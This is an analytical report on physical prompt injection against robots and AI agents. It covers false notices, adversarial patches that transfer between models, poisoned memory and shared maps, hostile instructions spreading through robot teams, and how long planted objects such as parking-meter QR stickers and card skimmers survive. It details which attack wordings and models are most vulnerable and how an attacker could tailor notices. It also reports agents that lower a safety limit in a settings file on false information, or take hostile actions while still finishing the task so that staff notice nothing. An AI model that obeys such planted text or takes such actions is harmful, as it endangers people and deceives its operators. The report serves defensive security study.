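The rates in every column range from 0% to 100%, and few models are near the averages of 34%, 37% and 49%. A model's maker doesn't reliably predict its rates either. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and its successor, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 4% and the hidden-stairs rate from 88% to 0%, while the wrong-exit rate more than doubled. A company that updates its robots' model could therefore stop an old notice from working, or make a previously harmless one work. The most vulnerable model here is from the Qwen family, whose 32-billion-parameter model resisted nearly all the notes on the sorting table. The two studies used different texts, tasks and scoring, so model size isn't the only difference between those results.

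Li and colleagues observe that larger models tended to be more vulnerable. This holds for most tasks within the Qwen2.5 pair and the GPT-4o pair, and it fits Burbano and colleagues' suggestion that models that read better are easier to mislead.

But a model can read a sign well and still ignore it. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, put short lines of text in a corner of images and asked seven models to plan either an image edit or a household robot's actions. Some lines were misleading, and others were helpful, such as a warning that a microwave was out of use. Most of the models detected the text more than 80% of the time. In the baseline runs, without the team's defenses, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading lines and only 3.7% of the helpful ones. GPT-4o followed 8.0% of the misleading lines and 65.0% of the helpful ones, and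 Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 11.5% and 9.3%. A robot planning with GPT-5 might drive past the false notice in the hospital, but on these figures it would probably also ignore a real one about a wet floor.

The misleading lines in that baseline were small and plain. When Chang and colleagues tried more insistent wording in the image-editing task, GPT-4o's rate rose from 8% to as much as 29%, while a small Qwen model's stayed below 6%. GPT-5's rate of zero therefore applies to one style of text, and a different notice might mislead it.

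Attacks on software agents can transfer between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people hid instructions in the emails, web pages and code that 13 models were processing. Attacks that beat the most resistant models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. The team published 95 attacks that had succeeded against a Qwen model but not against any closed commercial model. If printed notices behave in the same way, an attacker who wants to reach many fleets would do better to design for the most resistant model in the building. However, a notice has room for only a few words at a readable size, far fewer than a web page can hold.

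The competition's organizers repeated it every quarter up to August 2026 with frontier models, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). There is no such regular test for printed signs. The newest model in the sign studies above, Gemini 3 Flash, is about a year old, so it is unclear how this autumn's models respond to printed signs.

### Patterns computed on one model and tried on others

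An adversarial patch has no meaning for a model to read, which may be why patches were long less likely than written commands to transfer to other models. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, tried to make a patch that transfers between vision-language-action models. Using full access to one freely available model, OpenVLA-7B, they computed a single square pattern that fills about 5% of the camera image. They then tested it in a simulator on models they had not used to compute it. Two were versions of OpenVLA-OFT, which other researchers had built by training OpenVLA further. One version was a single model that handled all four groups of test tasks, and the other was a set of four models, each trained for one group. The third was π0, which has a different architecture and different training data.

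The table gives the percentage of tasks the simulated robot arm completed. The attack is meant to cause any kind of failure, so a lower percentage means a stronger attack.

| Model under attack | No patch | Patch from simulated data | Patch from real-robot recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four separate models | 97.00 | 43.50 | 61.50 |
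| π0 | 92.00 | 86.00 | 83.50 |

The patch nearly disabled one of the two close relatives of the model it came from and roughly halved the other's success rate. It barely affected π0, which is unrelated. The last column is headed "physical", which appears to mean that the team computed the patch from recordings of real robots, not that they put a printed patch in front of a camera. The tests in that column took place in the same simulator, and the success rates without a patch are identical. The team also tested a real robot on three tasks, and it failed every time with the patch in view, but a few filmed runs are too few to estimate a success rate.

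It is also unclear whether the patch's pattern caused the small drop for π0, because any unfamiliar square on a table might distract a robot. A year later, in *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by comparing their patch with a square of random colors in the same place. They computed the patch on a model called FastWAM and tested it in simulation on that model and four others. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which use predictions of how a scene will change to choose movements. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are vision-language-action models. The square patch was 25 centimeters wide and lay beneath an object the robot had to handle. Each figure is the percentage of 400 runs in which the robot completed its task.

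| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Computed patch | Effect beyond random, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source) | 95.50 | 62.25 | 35.25 | 27.00 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 41.75 | 50.50 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 41.25 | 44.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 49.25 | 38.25 |
| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 24.25 | 52.00 |

π0 lost about 17 points to the random square alone, more than it lost to the earlier patch. The computed patch lowered its score by another 52 points and did substantial damage to all five models. A second version of the patch, computed with a different measure of disturbance, gave similar results. Here one pattern does come close to affecting "every" robot, even though the attacker had access to only one of the five models.

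In the same study, Liu, Lin and colleagues recomputed the earlier method's patch on FastWAM and placed it beneath the objects. π0's success rate fell to 49.00%, compared with 86.00% in the original tests. Both the source model and the patch's position had changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A separate test shows that position matters a great deal. When the team moved their own patch to one of three fixed spots on the table, π0 completed between 50.00% and 77.00% of its tasks, and LaWAM between 80.25% and 91.25%.

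The result applies less to a corridor, because the patch works best directly under something the robot is reaching for, and a robot driving past a wall isn't reaching for anything. A packing table where robots from several companies pick up goods would be a closer match. Even there, the robots would probably have different arms and cameras, while the five models in the experiment all worked in the same simulated scenes. Printed copies of the patches also disrupted a real robot, but the experiment compared the five models only in simulation.

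### Shared visual features

Why should a pattern computed on one model disturb another at all? Before a model chooses a movement, its vision component turns the image into a long list of numbers, its features, which represent such things as edges, textures and objects. Separately trained models arrive at different numbers, but the lists can be related to each other. Lu and colleagues express this relation as

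$$f_{\text{target}}(x) = f_{\text{source}}(x)\,A + e(x)$$

where $x$ is the image, $f_{\text{source}}(x)$ holds the features that the attacker's model computes for it, and $f_{\text{target}}(x)$ holds those of the robot's model. $A$ is a fixed table of numbers that converts one list into the other, and $e(x)$ is whatever the conversion misses. On the models they compared, a conversion of this kind accounted for about 65% of the variation in the target's features.

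Suppose the patch shifts the source features by $\Delta z$. The target features then shift by $\Delta z\,A$ plus the change in the remainder. If that change is never larger than $\varepsilon$, the size of the target's shift, $\Delta g$, has a lower limit:

$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert \;\geq\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert - \varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which the conversion can scale a shift. If it isn't close to zero, an attacker who shifts the source model's features far enough also shifts the target model's, even without having seen the target model. This is why the team computed the patch to disturb features rather than to cause a particular wrong movement, which would depend more on the details of one model.

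The argument has two gaps. First, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ may be close to zero even when the conversion works well for most directions in feature space. Second, a shift in features doesn't necessarily cause a wrong movement. The results for π0 suggest that the second gap, or a weaker link between the features, can matter a lot in practice.

Patterns aimed at models that answer in text have transferred less well. Chang and colleagues added faint noise across whole images to change the plans of a Qwen model. With misleading goals, the noise succeeded 85% to 94% of the time on that model, depending on the method, but at most 14% of the time on InternVL and about 1% on GPT-4o. These figures don't apply directly to printed patches, which cover less of the image but can alter it much more strongly. Still, for robots that plan in words, a readable notice seems more likely to work across models, because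 it relies on the meaning of a sentence, which all these models have learned to understand.

### What happened with cars on sale

Laboratory tests can greatly overstate how well attacks transfer to commercial products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. The attacks use stickers to stop a car's camera system from detecting a traffic sign. The researchers computed each attack on two freely available detection models, then put altered stop signs and speed-limit signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove the cars past them. Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, source model, car and sign.

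In 28 of the 30 cases, the attack failed in all three runs. In the other two, it succeeded in all three runs, both times against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. No attack worked on the same car's speed-limit function, so success on one function did not predict success on the other, even within one vehicle.

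Wang and colleagues suspect that memory is part of the reason. Three of the four cars remembered a sign once they had detected it, even if the team hid it for a full minute, and forgot it only after driving past its position. An attack that hides a sign must then succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that shows a false sign needs to succeed only once. If there are $n$ such moments, and the attack works at each with an independent chance $q$, then

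$$P_{\text{hide}} = q^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{false sign}} = 1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and the false sign about 97%. The team tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so we can't assume their low success rate applies to a notice that adds false information, where a robot's memory would help the attacker.

Memory can't be the whole explanation either. The car without memory resisted every attack on its stop-sign function, while two attacks fooled the car that had it. More generally, a product contains more than a model. Its makers may have trained the detector on other data and added software around it, and an attacker who has practiced on a public model knows none of this. Commercial robots may differ from research models in the same ways, but no comparable test of them with planted signs or patches has appeared. The cars also used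 special-purpose sign detectors, whereas a delivery robot may well plan with a general model that the attacker can rent.

### The average over a mixed group of robots

All these rates enter into the same simple formula. If a share $w_i$ of the robots passing an object run model $i$, and the object succeeds on a share $p_i$ of those robots, the overall success rate is

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

The shares $w_i$ add up to 1 and are shares of the robots that pass this spot, not of the whole market. For a written notice, a robot that reads no text counts as a model with $p_i = 0$. If GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen each ran a third of the robots, and the rates from the sorting table applied, the false system update would succeed on (86 + 68 + 2) / 3 = 52% of them and the false operator override on 80%.

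Whether a variety of models brings this average down depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose three hospitals each have 30 robots that pass the same kind of notice, a false system update. If each hospital uses a single model, different from the other two, the expected numbers of hits are about 26, 20 and 1. If each hospital instead has ten robots running each model, it can expect about 16 hits. The expected total is about 47 either way. Variety therefore makes no difference, on average, to an attacker who doesn't know the models and so can't choose the hospital or the wording to suit them.

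If each hospital runs a single model, the attack disrupts nearly the whole fleet or hardly any of it, depending on which hospital the attacker happens to pick, whereas if each runs a mixture, about half the robots fail whichever hospital the attacker picks. The mixture is better for a hospital that can cope with 16 misplaced loads but not 26, and worse for one where a single hit is a disaster. If each robot responds independently, the hospital that runs only Qwen has a 55% chance of no hits (0.98 to the power of 30), while a mixed hospital has almost no chance of avoiding them. Independence is unlikely, though, because two robots with the same model, order and view will usually respond alike.

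An attacker who does know the models can choose the notice to fit them, and then variety can help. Let $p_{ik}$ be the success rate of notice $k$ on model $i$. Against a group of robots that all run model $i$, the attacker picks the notice with the highest $p_{ik}$. Against a mixture, one notice has to serve for all of them, so

$$\max_k \sum_i w_i\,p_{ik} \;\leq\; \sum_i w_i \max_k p_{ik}$$

The left side is the attacker's best result against the mixture, and the right side is the average of the best results against each group separately. The inequality holds because no notice can do better against a model than the notice that works best against that model. In an invented example, one notice works on 90% of the robots with model A and 10% of those with model B, and a second does the reverse. The attacker can succeed against 90% of a fleet that runs only one of the models, but only 50% of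 an evenly mixed fleet, whichever notice the attacker uses.

The results for the notes on the sorting table were much less favorable to the defenders. The false operator override had the highest average success rate and was at or near the top for each model. The published rates imply that it succeeded between about 40% and 48% of the time on Qwen and more than 90% of the time on both GPT-4o and Gemini. Tailoring the note to each model could therefore raise the attacker's average from 80% to about 83% at most. Running different models protects robots only if the models have different weaknesses, and a note that works on all of them removes most of that protection. A hospital that could choose would do better to run only Qwen, the most resistant model, because even the best of the 20 notes succeeded on it less than half the time.

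An attacker could also hang up two notices. In the invented example, a pair could bring the success rate against the mixture back to 90% if neither notice interfered with the other, but none of these experiments used a pair.

### Do different models share their weaknesses?

Algorithmic monoculture is economists' and computer scientists' term for the risk that many decision-makers depend on the same model. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave everyone worse off, because they all make the same mistakes. Related work proposes that models built from shared components, such as the same base model or training data, tend to fail together. The patch results fit this idea, since the earlier patch did the most harm to descendants of the model it came from.

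Buying models from different developers may give less variety than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models in pairs, looking only at questions that both models got wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when the company and architecture differed.

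The team also simulated a labor market in which each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent. For robots, the counterpart would be notices that mislead all the fleets in a building far more often than they would if the fleets' errors were independent.

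More recent commercial models show the same tendency. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions with known outcomes, and each pair's errors had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Possible causes include overlapping training data from the internet and similar training with human feedback, both of which could also lead models to defer to the same kinds of written authority. These studies make it plausible that models share weaknesses to signs, but they didn't test this, since they used exam questions, résumés and forecasts and involved no attacker.

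Agreement between models is also hard to interpret. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even when nothing else connects them. Notices similarly vary in strength. On the sorting table, GPT-4o and Gemini both ignored every ordinary label and usually obeyed false authority, so some of their agreement may reflect only how strong each note was. The cause makes no difference to an attacker choosing a notice, but it determines whether buying from another developer would help a hospital. With the false calibration notice, replacing half of a GPT-4o fleet with Gemini robots would have lowered the attack's success rate only from 89% to about 86%, whereas replacing half with Qwen robots would have lowered it to 46%.

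The number of robot brands in a building is therefore a poor measure of how varied its robots are. Two manufacturers may build on the same model, so their robots count as one group in the formula. Robots of the same brand may also run different versions of a model and respond to the same notice as differently as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash did.

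## What a robot carries away after it leaves the place

In the simplest case, the notice in the hospital corridor affects a robot only while it is in the camera's view. Suppose the medicine robot's planner makes a new plan every few seconds, using only its order and the latest image. After the robot turns the corner, the notice is no longer in the image, and the robot goes back to its original order. The cars in Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign tests likewise kept no memory of a sign after driving past it.

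Many planners, like the one in Gong and colleagues' formula, use every observation so far, not only the latest image, so the notice's text can stay in the model's input until the task ends. The effect outlasts the task only if the robot saves what it read and uses it later, or passes the instruction on to robots that never saw the notice.

### From a sticker to the robot's own map

A robot that fetches things often keeps a map of where it has seen them. The simulated household robot in *Not What You Asked For* divided its surroundings into 5-centimeter cubes and saved labels for the objects in them. When its vision system mistook a sticker with the word "cup" for the cup it had to fetch, the robot saved the label "cup" at the sticker's position. The program that chose where to drive and what to grasp then used the map without checking the label against a new image. In several runs, the robot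 recorded the sticker early, explored the room for some seconds and came back to pick it up.

The attack worked in 40 of 59 runs. In 37 the robot picked up the sticker, and in the other three it picked up a knife in front of it. The robot relied on the saved position in all 40. However, the sticker was back in view when the robot reached for it, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if someone had removed the sticker in the meantime. The researchers had also added the vulnerable classifier themselves, because the robot's standard detector doesn't respond to text. The map lasted only until the end of the run, so the result applies to memory within one task, not from one day to the next.

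### Memory and settings

Robots that work in one building for months need a longer-lasting record. *Meta-Memory* (2025) describes systems in which a VLM captions what the camera sees as the robot drives around, and the robot saves the captions to search later. One caption might falsely say that ward 6 is closed. If the robot gets an order for ward 6 the next morning, it finds the caption and plans as if the ward were closed. According to *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a false entry could also concern an object's location, a user's preference or a safety rule. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a false entry could make a robot repeat an unsafe action. Both 2026 papers are surveys, and neither reports a test in which a robot stored the text of a planted sign.

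The most detailed measurements come from software agents. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on series of tasks such as handling email and banking, with five different memory systems. They added one hostile text to something the agent read during the first task. Each later task began with only the user's request and whatever the memory system retrieved, so the text could affect it only through memory. The table gives the results for 93 series of similar tasks, using text that the team had not yet tuned to each memory system.

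| Step | Range across the five memory systems |
|---|---|
| The agent obeys the text in the task where it reads it | 21–25% of series |
| The memory keeps at least part of the text | 61–99% of series |
| The memory system retrieves it for a later task | 33–90% of later tasks |
| The agent obeys it in a later task | 8–21% of later tasks |

The text usually got into memory, but the agent acted on it much less often. On average, an agent with ten more tasks to do would obey the text 0.8 to 2.1 more times, or in 8–21% of those tasks. Tuning the text raised this range to 9–46%. In a harder test, with mixed tasks and about 50 earlier conversations already in memory, the agent obeyed the text in at most 5.3% of later tasks. A hospital robot with months of captions in memory is probably closer to this harder test. Even so, with one of the memory systems, 45% of the long series contained at least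 one later task in which the agent obeyed the text.

A changed setting can have a more reliable effect, because it applies even if no search retrieves it. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), Sun and Zhang tested AI agents that write code to control a robot arm. One attack used an email with the false information that a joint could turn at most 40 degrees. The agent then lowered the limit in the arm's settings file from 320 degrees to 40, and the new limit would apply to every later task until someone found and corrected it.

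The hostile texts succeeded in 9 or 10 of 11 simulated tasks, depending on the model, although not all of these tasks involved settings. The texts arrived in emails, software updates and the output of the arm's control software. The team's trials on a physical arm included no hidden instructions. A sign on a wall could have the same effect only if the model that reads it is also allowed to edit the settings. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a robot must determine both what a text in its surroundings means and what that text is allowed to change.

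### Maps that several robots share

If a fleet shares a map, one robot's mistake can affect another that has never been near the notice. The medicine robot records the corridor as closed and uploads the entry. A second medicine robot, on another floor, downloads the map and plans a detour, even if someone has since taken down the notice, because the map still shows the corridor as closed.

*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026) showed on three physical robots how false data can take over a shared map. Each robot used its own color and depth images to train a neural network that represented the room in three dimensions, and the robots repeatedly exchanged these networks. The attacker replaced about 90% of the messages from one robot with a network trained on an altered version of the room. The resulting map contained an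 obstacle that didn't exist, and a real hazard blended into the wall. By the team's measure of the distance between two networks, the final network was 0.028 from the attacker's, compared with 0.912 without an attack.

This attack came through a network link, so it shows how false data spreads once it is in the system, but not whether a sign could put it there. The defense also works on links. Each robot looks for evidence that a link is compromised, such as an unusual rate of messages, and uses the link's data only once it has enough evidence that the link is genuine. In the experiment, this kept out all the false data, and the resulting map differed from the normal one by only 2.3 centimeters. The defense would probably not stop an error caused by a planted object, because a robot that has misread a sign is still a genuine team member sending data over a genuine link.

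A method that checks the content of messages is better suited to this problem. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026), each drone compares the map data it receives with what it can see. A drone that flew past could discover that a reported obstacle doesn't exist. But if a robot wrongly reported a closure because of a notice that is still hanging there, a second robot with the same model might read the notice and confirm the report.

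### Messages and shared planners

Some robots coordinate by sending each other messages in ordinary language. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated robot teams that patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital or escorted hazardous cargo. The attacker could chat with only one robot and, over several rounds, persuaded it to adopt what looked like a team protocol. The robot sent the protocol to its teammates, and those that accepted it passed it on. Later messages triggered unsafe actions, such as leaving an assigned zone or switching on a camera where privacy rules forbade it.

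The team recorded 832 unsafe events. The entry robot triggered 320 of them directly, and the other 512, or 61.5%, came from messages that other robots forwarded. In 86 events the instruction had passed through at least five steps. The team's infectiousness score, which runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.52 to 0.90 across the scenarios and models. The score gives more weight to instructions that travel through several robots, so 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the robots were affected.

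A model's resistance to direct requests was a poor predictor of what happened inside the team. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, scored perfectly at refusing forbidden requests in a separate test, but its infectiousness in the warehouse was still 0.62. An attack through a planted notice would be harder than this one, because this attacker could hold a conversation and try again after a refusal. A notice has one fixed text, which must both mislead the first robot and make it pass the instruction on.

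If one model plans for the whole team, an instruction can spread without any messages between robots. *When Prompts Control Robots* tested this in a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini controlled up to three robots that had to put food in a refrigerator. Each request to the model contained every robot's observations, and the model replied with an action for each robot. The researchers added a false warning directly to one robot's observations, saying that a mug and an egg were contaminated and that the robots should break them. The study had 252 runs in total, with only five for each condition in the table.

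| Robots | Robot whose observations contained the text | Requests to the model | Runs in which a given teammate took a hostile action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First | Shared | 100% |
| 2 | Second | Shared | 0% |
| 3 | First | Shared | 60% for each teammate |
| 3 | Third | Shared | 0% |
| 2 (repeat) | First | Shared | 60% |
| 2 | First | Separate | 0% |
| 3 | First | Separate | 0% |

The same condition with two robots gave 100% in one set of runs and 60% in another, so the exact percentages mean little. The contrast between shared and separate requests is clearer. In the first set, the teammate averaged 2.0 hostile actions per run, compared with 0.6 for the robot whose observations contained the text. In three of those five runs, the robots obeyed the text and also put all the food away, so staff who checked only the refrigerator would have noticed nothing wrong.

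The text affected only robots that came later in the request. The researchers attribute this to the model choosing the first robot's action before it processes text about the second. That doesn't fit a single request, where the model receives all the observations before it writes any action, so the cause of the one-way pattern remains unclear.

Even with separate requests, an attack could still spread between the robots through their shared memory. The researchers tried 12 more texts, and 11 led to no hostile action by the teammate. The twelfth presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food the teammate was carrying. In five runs, this text entered the shared memory every time and appeared in the teammate's reasoning four times, but the teammate broke the egg only once, after finishing its own task. As with the software agents of Yang and colleagues, getting the text into memory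 was much easier than making a robot act on it.

### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose a notice causes $D$ direct hits, and each affected robot goes on to affect $R$ others on average. Those robots affect $R$ others each, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the total number of affected robots is

$$D + DR + DR^2 + \dots = \frac{D}{1-R}$$

With ten direct hits and $R = 0.2$, the terms 10, 2, 0.4, 0.08 and so on add up to 12.5 robots. The total is 20 with $R = 0.5$ and 100 with $R = 0.9$. If $R$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the spread ends only when no unaffected robots are left or someone intervenes.

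The longer a robot stores a false entry, the more robots it can mislead. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adapts an epidemic model to AI agents, in which an affected agent passes its state on at rate $\lambda$ and recovers or is reset at rate $\gamma$. If the robots are identical, each affected robot affects $R = \lambda/\gamma$ others on average, where $1/\gamma$ is the average time a robot stays affected. In an invented example, an affected robot misleads another once every ten hours on average. If it stays affected for two hours, $R$ is 0.2, and ten direct hits lead to an average total of 12.5 affected robots. If the false entry stays in its memory for eight hours, $R$ is 0.8, and the total is 50.

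According to the same work, $R$ has to be estimated for each deployment and can't be read from tests of a single step. In the formula, $R$ equals the share of affected robots that never saw the notice. Huang and colleagues' 61.5% figure for forwarded events counts events rather than robots, and one robot can cause several events, so the figure doesn't show that $R = 0.615$.

The formula also assumes that there are always more robots to affect. Suppose that ten pairs of robots work as in the first kitchen tests, and that the notice misleads the first robot in five pairs and the second robot in the other five. Five teammates then follow, so $R$ is 0.5 at the first step and the total is 15 robots. The formula gives 20 because it also counts robots that those teammates would go on to mislead, but a pair has no third robot.

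Other experiments suggest that $R$ can be very low. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tried to spread ideas through teams of six software agents writing code together. A harmful idea spread among agents running some models, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one teammate, the idea rarely spread further, and a brief warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune. The results may differ from those of Huang and colleagues because the messages were of a different kind. Robots in a team have to act on what their teammates tell them, and a false protocol looks more like ordinary coordination than an ideology does.

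### One owner or several

None of these experiments measured $R$ between robots of competing companies, so what follows is inference. $R$ is probably close to zero, because the medicine robots and the linen robots share no map, memory or planner, and neither company has a reason to let the other's robots instruct its own. Within one fleet, $R$ is probably higher. The robots share data, and *CILC* (2026), a study of joint mapping, notes that designers often assume complete trust between robots that work together. Robots in a fleet also often run the same model, so a text that misled one would probably mislead the next.

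In another invented example, each affected robot affects 0.5 others in its own fleet and 0.01 in the other. If the notice directly affects ten medicine robots, the total comes to about 20 medicine robots and 0.4 linen robots. Nearly all the danger to the linen fleet comes from its own robots driving past the notice. This would change if the hospital ran both fleets on one traffic system that accepted reports of closed corridors from any robot. *When Simultaneous Localization and Mapping Meets Wireless Communications* (2026) warns that exchanging map data with other machines or cloud servers gives attackers more ways in.

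In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), malicious instructions spread among software assistants that belonged to different users. Each assistant had a private memory and couldn't contact the others, but it read and wrote documents that the users exchanged. In the larger simulations, the instructions in one poisoned document spread to 60–80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight steps. In the main version of the attack, the assistants sent their new documents to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions. Without the server, the instructions lost detail as the assistants summarized and rewrote them.

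For robots, the equivalent of such a document would be something one company's robot writes and another's reads, such as a printed label or a message on a screen. Delivery robots probably write little like this, which is another reason to expect a low $R$ between owners. A robot that prints labels for the loads it hands over could be an exception.

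## How long a planted object stays before someone removes it

Nobody appears to have measured how long a notice, patch or trap aimed at robots lasts in a place where people can remove it. The nearest evidence concerns fake payment codes on parking meters, card skimmers in cash machines and fuel pumps, and unofficial road signs, all planted to deceive people. These lasted from a few hours to several years, depending largely on how visible they were and whether anyone had a reason to doubt them.

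### How a notice stops working

A nurse from the ward may read the notice in the hospital corridor, know that the ward is open and pull it off the wall. If nobody doubts the notice, a technician may find it while retracing the robot's route after a tray of medicines goes missing. A cleaner may throw it away without reading it, the tape may give way, or the attacker may come back for it. The notice may also stop affecting the robots while it is still on the wall, because someone parks a linen cart in front of it or a software update makes the robots ignore it.

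People find a planted notice sooner when it causes obvious trouble. If every medicine robot leaves its load in the side room, ward staff will probably complain within hours. A notice that only sends robots on a longer route could keep working for weeks, because the loads still arrive. Cleaning and restocking follow a schedule, so they can end an attack that nobody suspected.

Paper left outdoors also has to withstand the weather. For the experiment in *Hooked*, Geisler, Pöhn and Hommel (2024) wrapped their posters in cling film and left them up on a German research campus for two weeks in December.

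Dwell time can differ between fleets. After an update, a planted notice might stop affecting the medicine robots overnight but still mislead the linen robots.

### Fake codes on parking meters

The only parking case with a known beginning and end comes from Kelowna, British Columbia. City cameras recorded three people putting decals on parking machines at about 7 p.m. on 11 February 2026, according to Global News' *RCMP investigating after fraudulent QR codes found on 75 Kelowna parking meters* (2026). The decals carried QR codes that led to a fake payment site. The City of Kelowna's *Parking fraud scheme undone by alert staff* (2026) reports that parking staff noticed the decals the next day, checked every machine and removed about 75. The decals stayed up for less than a day, much of it at night, and officials know of no victims.

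The fake QR codes in Kelowna were easy to find because the city never puts QR codes on its machines, so staff could tell that any code was false without scanning it. There were also so many decals that spotting one led staff to all the others. A single notice on a hospital wall would be harder to find, because it hangs among genuine notices and there are no other fakes to lead staff to it. Rochester, Michigan, is a better comparison, since its parking meters have genuine codes. Police there checked all 709 meters and found fakes laid carefully over the real codes on 20 of them (Almond, 2024, *Scammers use bogus QR codes on parking meters to cash in*).

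Other cities know when they removed the stickers but not how long the stickers had been up. Staff in Mississauga, Ontario, responded within an hour of learning about roughly 80 stickers, but the City of Mississauga's *City warns about fraudulent QR codes on parking machines* (2026) doesn't report how long they had been there. The Resort Municipality of Whistler found stickers on 27 December, removed them by the next morning and believes they had been up only briefly. Cities also have a reason to publicize their quickest removals, so these may be faster than usual.

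QR code stickers on parking machines in Christchurch, New Zealand, deceived people before anyone removed them. In July 2026 someone put the stickers on about 120 of the council's machines, roughly half its total, and on machines belonging to other parking companies. The culprit also blacked out the screens with a marker pen so that drivers would use the code. Parking wardens noticed the stickers, according to the National Cyber Security Centre's *QR codes*. A person who claimed responsibility told Lynch (2026), in *Person claiming responsibility for Christchurch parking QR scam*, that "many people" had paid between 5 and 15 dollars. Police knew of only a small number of complaints, so if the claim is true, most of the victims never complained.

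Sometimes a victim is the first to report a planted object. Derbyshire County Council's *Don’t be fooled by scam QR codes on parking machines* (2024) describes a driver in Chesterfield, England, whose bank warned him about a suspicious payment. The investigation that followed found stickers on several machines. Gothamist's *Parking in NYC is hard enough* reported that the first warning in New York was a visitor's post on Reddit. A misled robot won't report the problem, so someone has to notice that its load is in the wrong place, and then suspect something on the wall rather than a fault in the robot.

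For the largest survey of these stickers, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'Quishing'* (2025), reporters sent information requests to every council and hospital trust in the United Kingdom. Of the 373 councils that replied, 123 had received reports of fake codes in their car parks during the previous year, and Sheffield reported them on all 370 of its ticket machines. Scammers had also targeted more than 20 hospitals. Council staff often removed stickers without recording where they had been, so it is hard to find out how long they stayed up. A cleaner who throws away a false notice to robots would leave just as little evidence of how long it had been there.

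Removing a planted object quickly may not end the attack. Officials in Denver told CBS News that the codes they had taken down could reappear, because nobody had caught the people responsible.

### Card skimmers

A skimmer copies data from payment cards as customers use a machine. Thieves can hide one inside a fuel pump, where it may stay for months. In *Please Pay Inside*, Bhaskar, Bland and colleagues (2019) gave volunteers and inspectors phones that scanned for skimmers' Bluetooth signals at 1,185 gas stations in six US states. They found 64 skimmers. The team later rechecked its old scans and found that it had overlooked two of these, which were still running six months after the phones first detected them.

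A skimmer copies an estimated 20 to 100 cards a day. At 20 a day, a skimmer that ran for six months could have copied about 3,600 cards if the thieves kept collecting the data. They may have stopped, since law enforcement officers told the team that criminals sometimes abandon a skimmer after a few days and move to another station. Unlike a skimmer, which earns its owner nothing once abandoned, a notice can go on misleading robots after its owner has left it.

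Police estimates for individual pumps are vaguer. Two skimmers in North Salt Lake, Utah, may have been in place for two to three weeks, according to KSL. Another Utah skimmer may have run for up to 60 days and cost its victims more than $11,000, according to The Register (2010).

The best averages are for cash machines and shop card readers. FICO, a company that monitors card fraud for banks, found that the average compromise in the United States lasted 36 days in 2014, 14 days in 2015 and 11 days in 2016. Better detection may explain part of the drop, but ATM Marketplace's *FICO* (2016) also reports the company's view that criminals were attacking machines for shorter periods to avoid detection. The person who planted the notice in the corridor might take it down early for the same reason, though that would mean a second visit in front of the security cameras.

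People disagree about who finds skimmers. In CBS News' *Card skimmers are popping up in the Pittsburgh area more often*, a police chief near Pittsburgh says ordinary people start most investigations. *Detecting Bluetooth Card Skimmers Hidden in Gas Pumps* (2018), a research presentation, calls complaints from individuals "very unreliable" and gives more weight to routine inspections and to card companies that notice many stolen cards from one location. They are probably describing different devices. A customer can see or feel a false cover snapped over a card reader, but not a circuit board inside a pump.

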